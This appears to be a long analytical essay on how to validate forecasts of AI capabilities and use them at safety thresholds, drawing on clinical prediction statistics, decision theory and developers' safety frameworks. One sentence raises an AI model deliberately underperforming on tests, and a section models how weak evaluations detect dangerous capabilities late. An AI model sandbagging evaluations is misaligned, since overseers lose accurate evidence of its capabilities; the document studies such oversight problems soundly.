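Ten hits in a row are only modest evidence that a forecaster's 90% intervals have 90% coverage. If misses are independent, such a run has a 35% chance of occurring when coverage is 90% (0.9¹⁰) and an 11% chance when it is 80%. Someone who thought both equally likely beforehand should now favour 90% by about three to one.

| True coverage | Chance of ten hits out of ten | Chance of three or more misses |
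|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 7% |
| 80% | 11% | 32% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 95% |

Ten forecasts are enough to detect severe overconfidence but not moderate overconfidence, and twenty are not much better. A method with 90% coverage would miss five or more of 20 forecasts only about 4% of the time, so five misses would be reasonable grounds for rejecting a method that claims 90% coverage. But a method with 80% coverage would miss that many only 37% of the time, so it would usually pass.

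To estimate coverage near 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a forecaster needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

independent forecasts. A developer that releases six AI models a year would take 23 years to collect them. And forecasts for related AI models are not independent. If they come in families of four and hits within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for clustered data raises the number to 345. Standard tests do not allow for this. *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) describes one, the Kupiec test, which checks coverage against its stated level but assumes that misses are independent.

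A short record can also make a good method look bad. With ten forecasts and a true coverage of exactly 90%, the observed coverage will differ from 90% by 7 percentage points on average. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) explains that this affects every measure that averages the size of errors and ignores their direction, because random errors above and below the truth add up instead of cancelling out. In one of the paper's examples, the true calibration error is 1 percentage point but the estimate averages 2.5. The paper proposes corrections, which matter most when the sample is small and the true error is close to zero.

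Medical researchers now calculate how many patients a validation needs. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) does this for a formula that predicts back pain on a scale from 0 to 100, which earlier researchers had tested on 53 people. Validating the formula takes 184 people to measure calibration in the large, 258 to measure the calibration slope and 886 to measure the share of variation that the formula explains. The number for the slope depends on that share, which was 40%. Ho and colleagues' index scores explained 85% of the variation in AI models' time horizons, and at that share the same calculation gives 32 models. That seems achievable, but much of the 85% reflects growth that any trend would predict, and the 32 models would have to be independent.

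### Choosing which results to leave out

Forecasters can get a longer record by testing a method on results they already have. What such a test shows depends on which AI models they leave out of the fit. The designs below run from the weakest evidence about a future AI model to the strongest:

| Left out | What can stay in the fit | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model | Its close relatives and later AI models | How well the method fills a gap in known data |
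| A whole family | The developer's other families and later AI models | How well it predicts a new family |
| A developer | Competitors' AI models, including later ones | How well it predicts a newcomer |
| All later releases | Only earlier AI models | How well it would have predicted the future, if hindsight did not influence the method |
| No result exists yet (a prospective forecast) | Everything known on that date | How well it predicts the future |

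Testing a method by leaving out one AI model makes it look too accurate if the model's relatives stay in the fit, because the forecaster can use them to estimate the family's level. In the earlier example, AI models scatter around their family's level with a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms, and families scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4. With three relatives in the fit, the forecaster can estimate the family's level with a standard error of 0.3/√3, or 0.17. The typical error for the missing AI model is then √(0.3² + 0.17²), or 0.35. For the first AI model of a new family, the family's level is unknown, so the typical error is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. If a forecaster bases 90% intervals on the 0.35 figure, they will cover the results of only about 75% of first models in new families.

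Ecologists have the same problem, because their data come from neighbouring sites and related species. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) found that if the goal is to predict new data, leaving out whole blocks of related data is nearly always more appropriate than leaving out cases at random. It recommends doing so even when the errors show no visible correlation. According to *Prediction & Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data* (2020), leaving out cases at random seems to measure the error in filling in missing values rather than the error in predicting somewhere new.

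The loss of accuracy on a new family of AI models varies widely. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) predicts missing benchmark scores from a few known ones. On most of its datasets, predictions were worse for a family left out entirely than in an ordinary random test. On one dataset, the predictions explained 87% of the variation within one family but only 32% within another. *ModelLens* (2026) tests a system that recommends AI models for a given task. Removing all the modern families from the system's training data reduced the quality of its rankings by only 4.9% overall. Ranking quality barely fell for families that resembled older ones, but it fell far more for those with new architectures or training data, such as DeepSeek and Qwen. An average over all families would hide this larger drop, and forecasts for frontier AI models often concern such families.

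Leaving out the right AI models does not help if their results still influence the method in some other way, so forecasters have to repeat every step of the fit without them, including the calculation of any capability index. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) does this but then picks the best of several methods by their errors on the left-out AI models, and acknowledges that this makes the chosen method's errors look too small. If six methods are equally good and chance shifts each measured error by about 1 point, the method with the smallest measured error will look about 1.3 points better than it is, on average.

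A backtest, which leaves out all later releases, imitates real forecasting only if the forecaster uses the scores available at the time, not evaluators' later revisions. Even then, hindsight can influence the choice of curve, and only a prospective forecast rules that out.

The most demanding test is not always the most relevant. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that researchers should test a formula on the patients for whom doctors will use it. A hospital in Manchester that wants to use a formula for diagnosing heart attacks learns little from how well the formula works in Australia. Similarly, a developer forecasting its own next AI model can use its earlier ones, so it should test the method on its own later releases. Leaving all of one developer's models out of the data and forecasting them is more relevant to a regulator assessing a company's first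 AI model.

### Corrections and what they cost

Shrinkage is one way to keep forecasts from becoming too extreme. An ordinary fit chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. Ridge regression, a common form of shrinkage, minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared coefficients

The second term pulls the coefficients towards zero, more strongly when λ is larger. Forecasters usually choose λ by testing several values on data they left out of the fit. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted AI models' scores on whole benchmarks from 5% of the questions, using results from 30 other AI models. Replacing the final step of existing methods with a more flexible kind of ridge regression made their predictions more accurate.

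Shrinkage pulls forecasts towards the average, so it can underestimate an exceptional AI model's capabilities. Shrinking a growth rate towards zero would also lower the predicted rate of progress, which could falsely reassure a developer. When a growth rate is based on a few recent AI models, shrinking it towards the long-run rate is safer.

Pooling by family applies the same idea to differences between families. If n AI models from a family have averaged some distance above the trend, the forecast for the next one keeps only part of that distance:

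share kept = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation between families and s is the standard deviation within them. With the values above, 0.4 and 0.3, the share is 64% after one AI model and 84% after three. If a family's first AI model has a time horizon 65% above the trend, the forecast for its second is therefore 38% above the trend. This reduces the error for known families but not for new ones, and it requires enough families to estimate τ.

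Neither of these corrections helps if the curve has the wrong shape. Forecasters can deal with that by reporting the results of every reasonable specification. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of time horizons, fitted four growth curves that matched the data about equally well. It then estimated when time horizons would reach 125 years:

| Growth curve | Average date | 95% interval |
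|---|---|---|
| Exponential | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic, which accelerates | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | None |

A forecaster who reported only the exponential curve would have treated any date before June 2031 as very unlikely, but two of the other curves have average dates earlier than that. The choice of statistical model also affects estimates of current capability. METR had estimated an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the reanalysis put it at 0.8 minutes because it allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. In a comment on the post, a statistician who works with METR described a similar analysis that gave recent AI models 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that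 rough estimates of how long tasks take humans had inflated the differences in difficulty.

Reporting the forecast from every specification produces a wide range, and someone still has to decide which specifications are reasonable. Analysts could include an implausible curve to make the range look alarming, or omit an inconvenient one to make it look reassuring. Agreement between curves is also weak evidence that the forecast is right, because they are all fitted to the same data.

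A forecaster can also include an explicit chance that the trend will break. In the earlier example with a central forecast of 10 hours, a new AI model had a 6% chance of exceeding 20 hours. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a jump that doubles the central forecast, in which case the chance of exceeding 20 hours is 50%. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 10%

This correction depends heavily on the chance of a jump, which nobody can estimate well, but a forecast that leaves out jumps assumes that chance is zero. Anthropic's first nine record-setting models, up to Claude Mythos Preview, included one apparent jump in eight steps. If the steps are independent, the 95% interval for the chance of a jump is 0.3% to 53%, and the chance of exceeding 20 hours could be anywhere from 6% to 29%.

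Conformal prediction sets the margin of error for a forecast from the method's past errors, without assuming that those errors follow a particular distribution. The forecaster ranks the method's past errors on cases outside the fit from smallest to largest, ignoring sign, and uses one near the top as the margin. For a 90% interval based on n past errors, the margin is the error at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 past errors, this is the 18th. With nine, it is the largest, and with fewer than nine, the interval has to be infinite.

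These intervals contain the next result at least 90% of the time if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely. The newest error is then no more likely than any other to be the largest. Frontier AI models aren't exchangeable, because they arrive in order of increasing capability and the next one usually lies beyond all the data. If errors grow with distance from the data, the intervals will be too narrow.

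Adaptive conformal prediction widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit. With typical settings, a miss might raise the level of the next interval from 90% to 94.5%, while a hit lowers it to 89.5%. This keeps coverage close to its target even when conditions change, but only over many forecasts. An AI developer might get six results a year, whereas electricity forecasters get new prices every day. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends judging methods by proper scores, such as the interval score, when the data are not exchangeable.

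After each model release, a forecaster can recalibrate, using past results to correct the next forecast. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, a model that predicts the risk of ovarian cancer, every strictly proper measure improved. Discrimination stayed the same because the patients' order by predicted risk did not change.

They had 894 patients, and the same correction is unreliable with only five AI models. In the small example, it adds one doubling to the average forecast and multiplies differences from that average by 0.6. All five corrected forecasts are then within a factor of 1.4 of the results, but this overstates the correction's accuracy because it was fitted to those same results. The 95% interval for the multiplier, or slope, runs from 0.23 to 0.97. If the next forecast were 64 hours, the corrected value would be 42 hours, but slopes at the ends of that interval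 would give 15 or 117 hours. With so few results, it is usually better to correct only the average error, and only partly. A recalibrated method also has no track record yet, because the earlier hits and misses came from the uncorrected method.

### Does validation ever end?

Doctors often call a prediction formula "validated" after one successful test on new patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* says the term is ill defined and can be mistaken for a sign of approval. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that no number of tests can validate a formula permanently, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

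EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In 2001, the average predicted risk in Britain and Ireland was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. EuroSCORE still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but it now predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred. One likely reason is that care had improved, so patients with the same characteristics were less likely to die. Forecasts of AI capabilities from training compute become too low for a similar reason, because better training methods get more capability from the same compute.

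Differences between places can be just as large. When researchers tested a formula for predicting COVID-19 deaths in 24 groups of patients, the ratio of observed to expected deaths averaged 0.65. The 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the formula could overestimate deaths fourfold in one group and underestimate them by nearly half in another.

Some changes should do less damage to a forecast than others. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) shows that a well-calibrated formula that predicts an outcome from its causes stays calibrated when only the mix of patients changes. A forecast from training compute also predicts an outcome from a cause, so it should stay calibrated if developers merely train more large AI models, but not if they change how they train them. When the predictor and the outcome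 share a cause, as yellow fingers and lung cancer share smoking, a change in how common that cause is can upset both calibration and discrimination. Predicting a time horizon from benchmark scores looks more like this second case, since both depend on an AI model's underlying abilities.

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the usual external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a formula on its own patients before using it, then retest it regularly and update it when needed. The paper's main example is the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis. Epic had reported AUROC values of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64, not much better than guessing. Epic then announced that it would adapt the next version to each site. Youssef and colleagues also suggest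 that a hospital first run a new tool in "silent mode", recording its predictions without acting on them. An AI developer could do the same by recording forecasts for several releases before relying on them.

Other researchers accept the need for repeated tests but doubt that local tests can replace all other tests. Sperrin and colleagues warn that many locally adapted formulas would be hard to maintain and track. They also point out that doctors always use a formula after its last test, so some gap in time remains however often a hospital repeats the test. One hospital's record also cannot show how much performance varies between hospitals, which researchers learned about the COVID-19 formula only by comparing 24 groups. Riley and colleagues, who also regard validation as continual, think a formula that has worked in more places is more likely to work in an untested one.

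The proposal is harder to apply to AI because it relies on a steady supply of local data. A hospital can collect hundreds of new cases in a few months, but a developer that rechecks its method after each release gets only one new result each time and may mistake random variation for a real change. The developer can learn more by combining its few results with those of other companies and giving its own more weight, as in pooling by family.

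Acting on predictions also makes them harder to check. *From bedside to bench* notes that validation after deployment brings its own challenges, and Van Calster and colleagues describe one of them. If doctors treat the patients whom a formula identifies as high-risk, fewer of them fall ill, and the formula seems to have overestimated their risk. Likewise, a developer that forecasts dangerous biology capabilities in its next AI model might remove biology texts from the training data. The finished model would then score below the forecast, even if the forecast was right about the model as originally planned. Testing a version without safety training would not solve this, because that version would also have been trained without those texts.

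## When is a forecast good enough to guide a decision at a safety threshold?

A forecasting method can be worth acting on even if its record isn't perfect. How accurate it has to be depends on the action and on how bad each possible mistake would be. A 6% chance that an AI model will cross a capability threshold may justify two extra weeks of testing but not the cancellation of a training run.

### How likely does a crossing have to be?

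Suppose a developer must decide whether to install stronger safeguards before it finishes training an AI model. If it installs them and the AI model stays below the threshold, it has wasted their cost, C. If it goes without them and the AI model crosses, it suffers a net loss L, which is the harm the safeguards would have prevented minus what they would have cost. In the other two cases the developer chose correctly, so the loss is zero. If p is the probability of a crossing, the expected losses are

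with safeguards: (1 − p) × C

without safeguards: p × L

Installing the safeguards is better when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 19 times C, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%.

In the earlier example with nine AI models, the central forecast for a new model was 10 hours and the capability threshold was 20 hours. The interval for the trend implied a 1.5% chance that the new model would cross the threshold, so a developer who used it would not install safeguards. The correct prediction interval implied a 6% chance, which is high enough to justify them. At 6%, the expected loss is 0.06 × 19C, or 1.14C, without safeguards and 0.94C with them. A developer who believed the 1.5% figure would have estimated the loss without safeguards at only 0.29C.

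Nobody knows L precisely for harms such as an AI-assisted biological attack, but the developer only needs to know whether L is more than (1 − p)/p times C. If p is 6%, safeguards are worthwhile if a missed crossing would be at least 16 times as bad as a needless precaution. That multiple rises to 66 if p is 1.5% and falls to 7 if p is 13%, as it was for an AI model from a new family.

The probability used in the rule should already allow for uncertainty about the forecasting method. Riley and colleagues show why with the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. By the rule above, he considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. His risk estimated from a fitted formula is 0.051, so he should have the biopsy. But when the team refitted the formula to many resampled datasets, his average estimated risk was 0.047, which is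 below his threshold for having one. Such reversals are most likely when the first estimate is close to the threshold and the distribution of estimates is heavily skewed.

Uncertainty lowered this patient's risk, but when the central forecast is below the threshold, uncertainty usually raises the chance of a crossing, because a wider range puts more probability above the threshold. Averaging probabilities can also lead to a different decision from a majority vote. If three equally plausible growth curves give crossing probabilities of 2%, 4% and 15%, the average is 7%. A developer with a 5% cut-off should take the precaution, even though two of the three probabilities are below 5%.

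Once the developer has the average, the spread of the estimates doesn't change which action is better for now, but it does affect whether to look for more evidence before acting. For example, a doctor might order another test if 60% of a patient's uncertainty distribution is below the cut-off and 40% is above it.

### Net benefit and decision curves

A method's typical error does not show whether decisions based on it turn out well. Medical statisticians measure this with net benefit, which counts correct warnings and subtracts false alarms, weighted by how much less they matter:

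net benefit = crossings caught − (C/L) × false alarms

Analysts usually divide both counts by the number of cases. A decision curve plots net benefit against the cut-off for the method and for two simple policies, taking the precaution every time and never taking it, the second of which always has a net benefit of zero.

Here is an invented record of 100 releases, ten of which crossed a threshold:

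| Cut-off | L relative to C | Releases flagged | Crossings caught | Net benefit of the method | Net benefit of always taking the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 60 | 9 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 5% | 19 times | 30 | 8 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 4 times | 14 | 6 | 4.0 | −12.5 |

At cut-offs of 5% and 20%, using the method is better than always or never taking the precaution. At 1%, it is worse than always taking it, because one of the 40 releases given a probability below 1% crossed the threshold, a rate of 2.5%. A developer who would act on a 1% risk would do better to ignore the forecasts and take the precaution every time.

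Barreñada and colleagues used a related measure, relative utility, in their ovarian cancer study. It is a method's improvement over the better simple policy, divided by the improvement a perfect method would achieve. In the 5% row, a perfect method would have a net benefit of 10, so this method's relative utility is (6.8 − 5.3) / (10 − 5.3), or about a third. The cancer formulas had positive relative utility on average, although they often disagreed about individual patients.

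### Can benefit to a group justify a shaky forecast?

Barreñada and colleagues think doctors can use such formulas despite the disagreement. They argue that a decision rule is justified if it benefits patients as a group, for example by being cost-effective, but that doctors should still consider the uncertainty when they discuss options with a patient.

This defence relies on having many cases. If 1,000 patients each have a 4% risk of cancer and none has surgery, the hospital will miss about 40 cancers, and nearly always between 28 and 52. It can later count them to check whether the 4% was right. But a developer that releases six AI models without extra safeguards, each with a 4% chance of crossing a threshold, has a 22% chance of missing at least one crossing. If none of them crosses it, the developer has learned little about whether the 4% was right, because six models with a 20% chance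 each would also produce no crossings 26% of the time.

The decision rule minimises the expected loss of even a single choice, provided that p is right. Doctors make such decisions many times, which lets them check p and brings their total losses close to the expected figure, but a developer with six releases has neither advantage.

The clinical argument also assumes that losses can be summed across cases. A hospital can weigh one missed cancer against 19 needless operations because both will recur and neither prevents it from treating the next patient. If one AI model caused a catastrophe, good decisions about later models could not make up for it. A regulator that oversees many companies has more cases to learn from but still faces this problem. If each of 50 releases a year has a 4% chance of a missed crossing, the regulator should expect two missed crossings a year, and the public bears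 the harm from both.

What remains of the clinical defence is the rule, with a much larger L and so a much lower cut-off. The nine-model example shows what this demands of a forecast. With the same scatter and the same 20-hour threshold, the developer could go without safeguards only if the central forecast were below these values:

| A missed crossing compared with a needless precaution | Cut-off | Highest acceptable central forecast |
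|---|---|---|
| 19 times as bad | 5% | 9.5 hours |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 6.2 hours |
| 999 times as bad | 0.1% | 3.1 hours |
| 9,999 times as bad | 0.01% | 1.3 hours |

The last two rows are too optimistic, because nine data points provide almost no information about one-in-a-thousand events. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new training method has made the trend irrelevant, and that in that case the AI model has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold. The overall chance of crossing is then at least 0.5%, however low the central forecast is, so this trend could never justify going without safeguards at a cut-off of 0.1%. Such a change is plausible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in relevant capabilities with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misalignment, the risk that AI models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

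### Using forecasts to schedule tests

The cut-off also depends on the cost of the precaution, C, which varies greatly. An extra test costs much less than new security for a model's weights or a halt in training, so even a rough forecast can justify extra testing.

Suppose the forecast is again 6% and L is 19 times C, and a test detects 90% of AI models above the threshold and wrongly flags 5% of those below it. If the AI model passes, the chance that it is above the threshold falls from 6% to 0.7%. If it fails, the chance rises to 53%. A developer that installs safeguards only after a failed test has an expected loss of 0.16C, compared with 0.94C for installing them without testing. The test is therefore worth up to 0.78C if the developer still has time to act on the result.

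Developers already use trends in this way when they watch benchmark scores during training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a jump above the historical pattern can prompt an immediate investigation and, if that confirms a concern, tighter security for the rest of the training run. An unexpectedly low score can also prompt an investigation, since the test may be faulty or the AI model may be deliberately underperforming. Some developers specify in advance how large a performance gain, or how long an interval, will trigger a fuller assessment.

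The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for "early warning evaluations". The company sets an alert threshold below the level of real concern, so that an AI model should not reach that level between two rounds of testing without first triggering the alert. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or change the alert threshold. It can therefore use a forecast of the pace of progress to help decide when to test, but it relies on the test results to determine whether a model has triggered the alert.

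### Using forecasts to prepare safeguards

Safeguards can take longer to build than a test takes to run, so a developer may have to start on them before there is anything to test. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. To support this kind of planning, the July 2025 version of the Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin, which can reflect how accurate similar past assessments were.

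The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers install safeguards that should be sufficient for every plausible result and finish their detailed tests during a limited release. To choose those safeguards, they need the upper end of a prediction interval rather than the central forecast. In the nine-model example, they would prepare for a time horizon of 25 hours, although they expect 10.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress, and expecting that doubling can be enough to trigger it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which better algorithms and more compute together normally produce a ninefold gain each year. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain.

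On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future AI models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it published its judgment that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the one to investors was about where the company's research is heading, not about a single AI model.

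The decision rule would have called for precautions earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. This implies a roughly 50% chance that the true rate had at least doubled. If METR's range is a 95% interval and the uncertainty was just as wide before, that chance passed 5% when the central estimate was only about 1.4 times the earlier rate.

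Much of the public dispute was about a narrower point. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR, according to Zinner, calculated 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. For a decision about precautions, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible compared with the width of the interval.

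Crossing this threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training. Its plan includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, systematic checks of its AI models' behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The planned preparations are burdensome, but much less so than a halt, so a fairly uncertain forecast can justify them.

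OpenAI has taken a precautionary approach with results from the AI model itself. Its policy for severe risks is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an AI model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The decision rule is much closer to acting when a level cannot be ruled out than to waiting for proof that a model has reached it.

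The Astra announcement also shows why earlier warning is useful. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from the time of the 2025 update, points out that OpenAI had specified its responses to High capability but not yet to Critical capability. A test result that arrives a few days before the decision leaves little time to work out a response. With a forecast, OpenAI could have started that work months earlier.

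### Using forecasts to skip tests

A developer that skips a test because of a forecast may have no later chance to correct a mistake. Running an unnecessary test also does little harm compared with missing a dangerous capability, so developers should skip a test only when the forecast probability of that capability is very low.

The Frontier Model Forum says that simulating large parts of an attack takes too many resources to do for every AI model. Its members typically exempt from testing models that they expect to remain well below the frontier on general reasoning and practical tasks. Some also exempt small training runs, unless the model has a worrying speciality, such as being trained mainly on biological sequences. When in doubt, members may test too many models, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

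These exemptions are easiest to defend when the AI model is far from a threshold. If its forecast time horizon is 30 minutes and the threshold is 20 hours, an error by a factor of ten would not change the decision. If the forecast is 10 hours, an error by a factor of two would be enough to change it.

The EU Code allows lighter treatment for an AI model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. This still means inferring one model's safety from another's, but it uses the finished model's scores and so avoids the risk of extrapolating a trend.

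Comparisons between AI models also affect how often Anthropic publishes risk analyses. Its regular reports come out every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse a newly released model only if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. An error in that comparison could leave a dangerous model without a published analysis for several months.

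Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer, so that AI models that passed its tests would still be a factor of six in scaling away from a dangerous level. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it confidently. It relied on rough predictions and dropped the fixed number in October 2024. It considered the risk minimal at the time but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

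A fixed buffer would also have provided less time as progress sped up. At a ninefold gain each year, a factor of six lasts nearly ten months, but when progress is twice as fast, it lasts less than five. If safeguards take eight months to build, the buffer is large enough only at the slower rate.

These choices increasingly matter outside the companies that made them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that such company policies served as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

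### When tests find dangers late

Forecasts are not the only evidence that can be biased. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, worked out mathematically how late testers might notice that AI models have crossed a threshold. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assume that testers report the most severe danger that any test detects. The report can then be too low but never too high. If the true level is y and the tests are equally sensitive everywhere, the chance that the reported level is no higher than x is

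P(report ≤ x) = e^(−k(y − x))

where a larger k means more sensitive tests. Except at very low levels of danger, the report is on average about 1/k below the truth.

Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 and let the true danger rise by 1 in each period. They compared sensitive tests (k = 2) with weak ones (k = 0.5), and then reduced k to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had built tests for more severe dangers:

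| Tests | Average delay | Chance of never noticing the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive at every level | 0.5 periods | Almost none |
| Weak at every level | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| Sensitive up to level 6, then almost none | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, then almost none | 1.3 periods | 40% |

The delays include only the crossings that testers eventually notice, so the last delay is shorter than the second. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rose past 80%, even for tests that were sensitive at lower levels. But if testers put all their effort into severe dangers, they cannot track progress toward the threshold and may be unprepared when they find that an AI model has crossed it. The team recommends dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for worse dangers.

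The numbers are illustrative, real dangers do not lie on a single scale, and the calculation leaves out the false alarms that real tests can give. But it shows how weak tests can also mislead a forecaster. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, a trend fitted to their results has about the right slope but runs too low, so the predicted crossing is about 1/k periods late.

If sensitivity drops, the slope is wrong too. With tests that are sensitive only up to level 6, the formula gives an average report of 5.5 when the true danger is 6, and 6.4 when it is 10. A forecaster who extended this trend would put progress at less than a quarter of its real pace. Neither a backtest nor a comparison with the next test result would reveal the error, because both use the same tests.

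Better tests help only if the developer acts on the results. Bova and colleagues warn that staff with a tight deadline may dismiss early warnings as false alarms and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

### Should forecasts count at a threshold at all?

Forecasts, like comparisons of benchmark scores, are least reliable close to a threshold, where the decision is hardest. How serious this is depends on how the forecast is used. The developer loses C if a bad forecast triggers a needless precaution, but the loss is L if it leads the developer to skip a necessary one. So a developer could use forecasts to add precautions but never to remove them.

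Such a one-way rule, under which forecasts can never excuse a test, is attractive near a threshold. Applied to every AI model, it would make developers examine thousands of small models as closely as their largest ones, leaving less time for the models that matter. It is more practical to let a forecast excuse a test only when the AI model is many times below the threshold, with a larger margin for more severe dangers.

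Comparing a single trend with a threshold may also be misleading, because capabilities grow unevenly across domains and, as CSIS stresses, the danger depends on who uses the AI model. Laboratory advice from an AI model may be of little use to someone without a laboratory but give a well-equipped team the last information it needs. Separate forecasts for each domain and type of user would be more relevant, but each would be based on less data and so have a wider range.

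Outsiders often cannot check a company's forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing does not say which future AI models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future AI models during its investigation, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing them. This secrecy would matter more if Anthropic had used the forecasts to declare that a threshold was still far off. When a company skips a precaution because of a private forecast, it asks the public to accept a risk that only the company can assess.

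Waiting for observed results is also risky, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is over. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. A developer that refuses to use forecasts must still choose whether to act or wait, and if it waits, it is behaving as though the chance of crossing the threshold were below its cut-off.

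When a precaution is easy enough to take, a developer can take it without settling how likely it is that a model has crossed a safety threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold that its policy then set for automated AI research. But it found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out and thought its assessments had become too subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had already promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A company cannot use this approach for a long halt in training, because it would lose too much by halting every time it was unsure.

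## What should a published forecast report?

Outsiders can check a capability forecast only if the forecaster publishes enough about it. Medical researchers published thousands of clinical prediction models without essential details, and their field responded with rules on what to report. Evaluators now have similar rules for tests of AI models, but these barely cover forecasts.

### Why medicine has reporting rules

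During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to publish formulas for diagnosing patients and predicting who would become seriously ill. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, an early review, had found 66 by April 7, 2020. Riley and colleagues cite a later review of 606 formulas for prognosis, which rated 545 of them (90%) at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the studies had probably made the formulas look more accurate than they were.

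Incomplete reporting is a separate problem, because nobody can test a formula without knowing it. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* describes a team's attempt to test Covid-19 formulas on hospital patients in low- and middle-income countries. Of 144 eligible formulas, the team excluded 35 because of a high risk of bias in the choice of patients or predictors, and 94 because its data had too few of the necessary measurements. For 11 of the remaining 15, the authors had neither published the full formula nor supplied it when asked by email, so the team could test only four.

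### Rules for authors and for assessors

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of what to report about a clinical prediction model. It has 27 items, many with several parts, and replaces a checklist from 2015. The team started with 65 candidate items and narrowed them down through two surveys of researchers, doctors, patients and others, followed by a meeting.

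Some items let other researchers repeat the work. Authors should state where and when they collected the data, whom they excluded, exactly what outcome they predict and how far ahead, and every step in building the formula. They should also publish the formula. Other items make it harder to present only flattering results. For example, authors should say whether they registered the study, explain why they omitted any data, and report accuracy with confidence intervals. They should also disclose who funded the study and what role the funder played.

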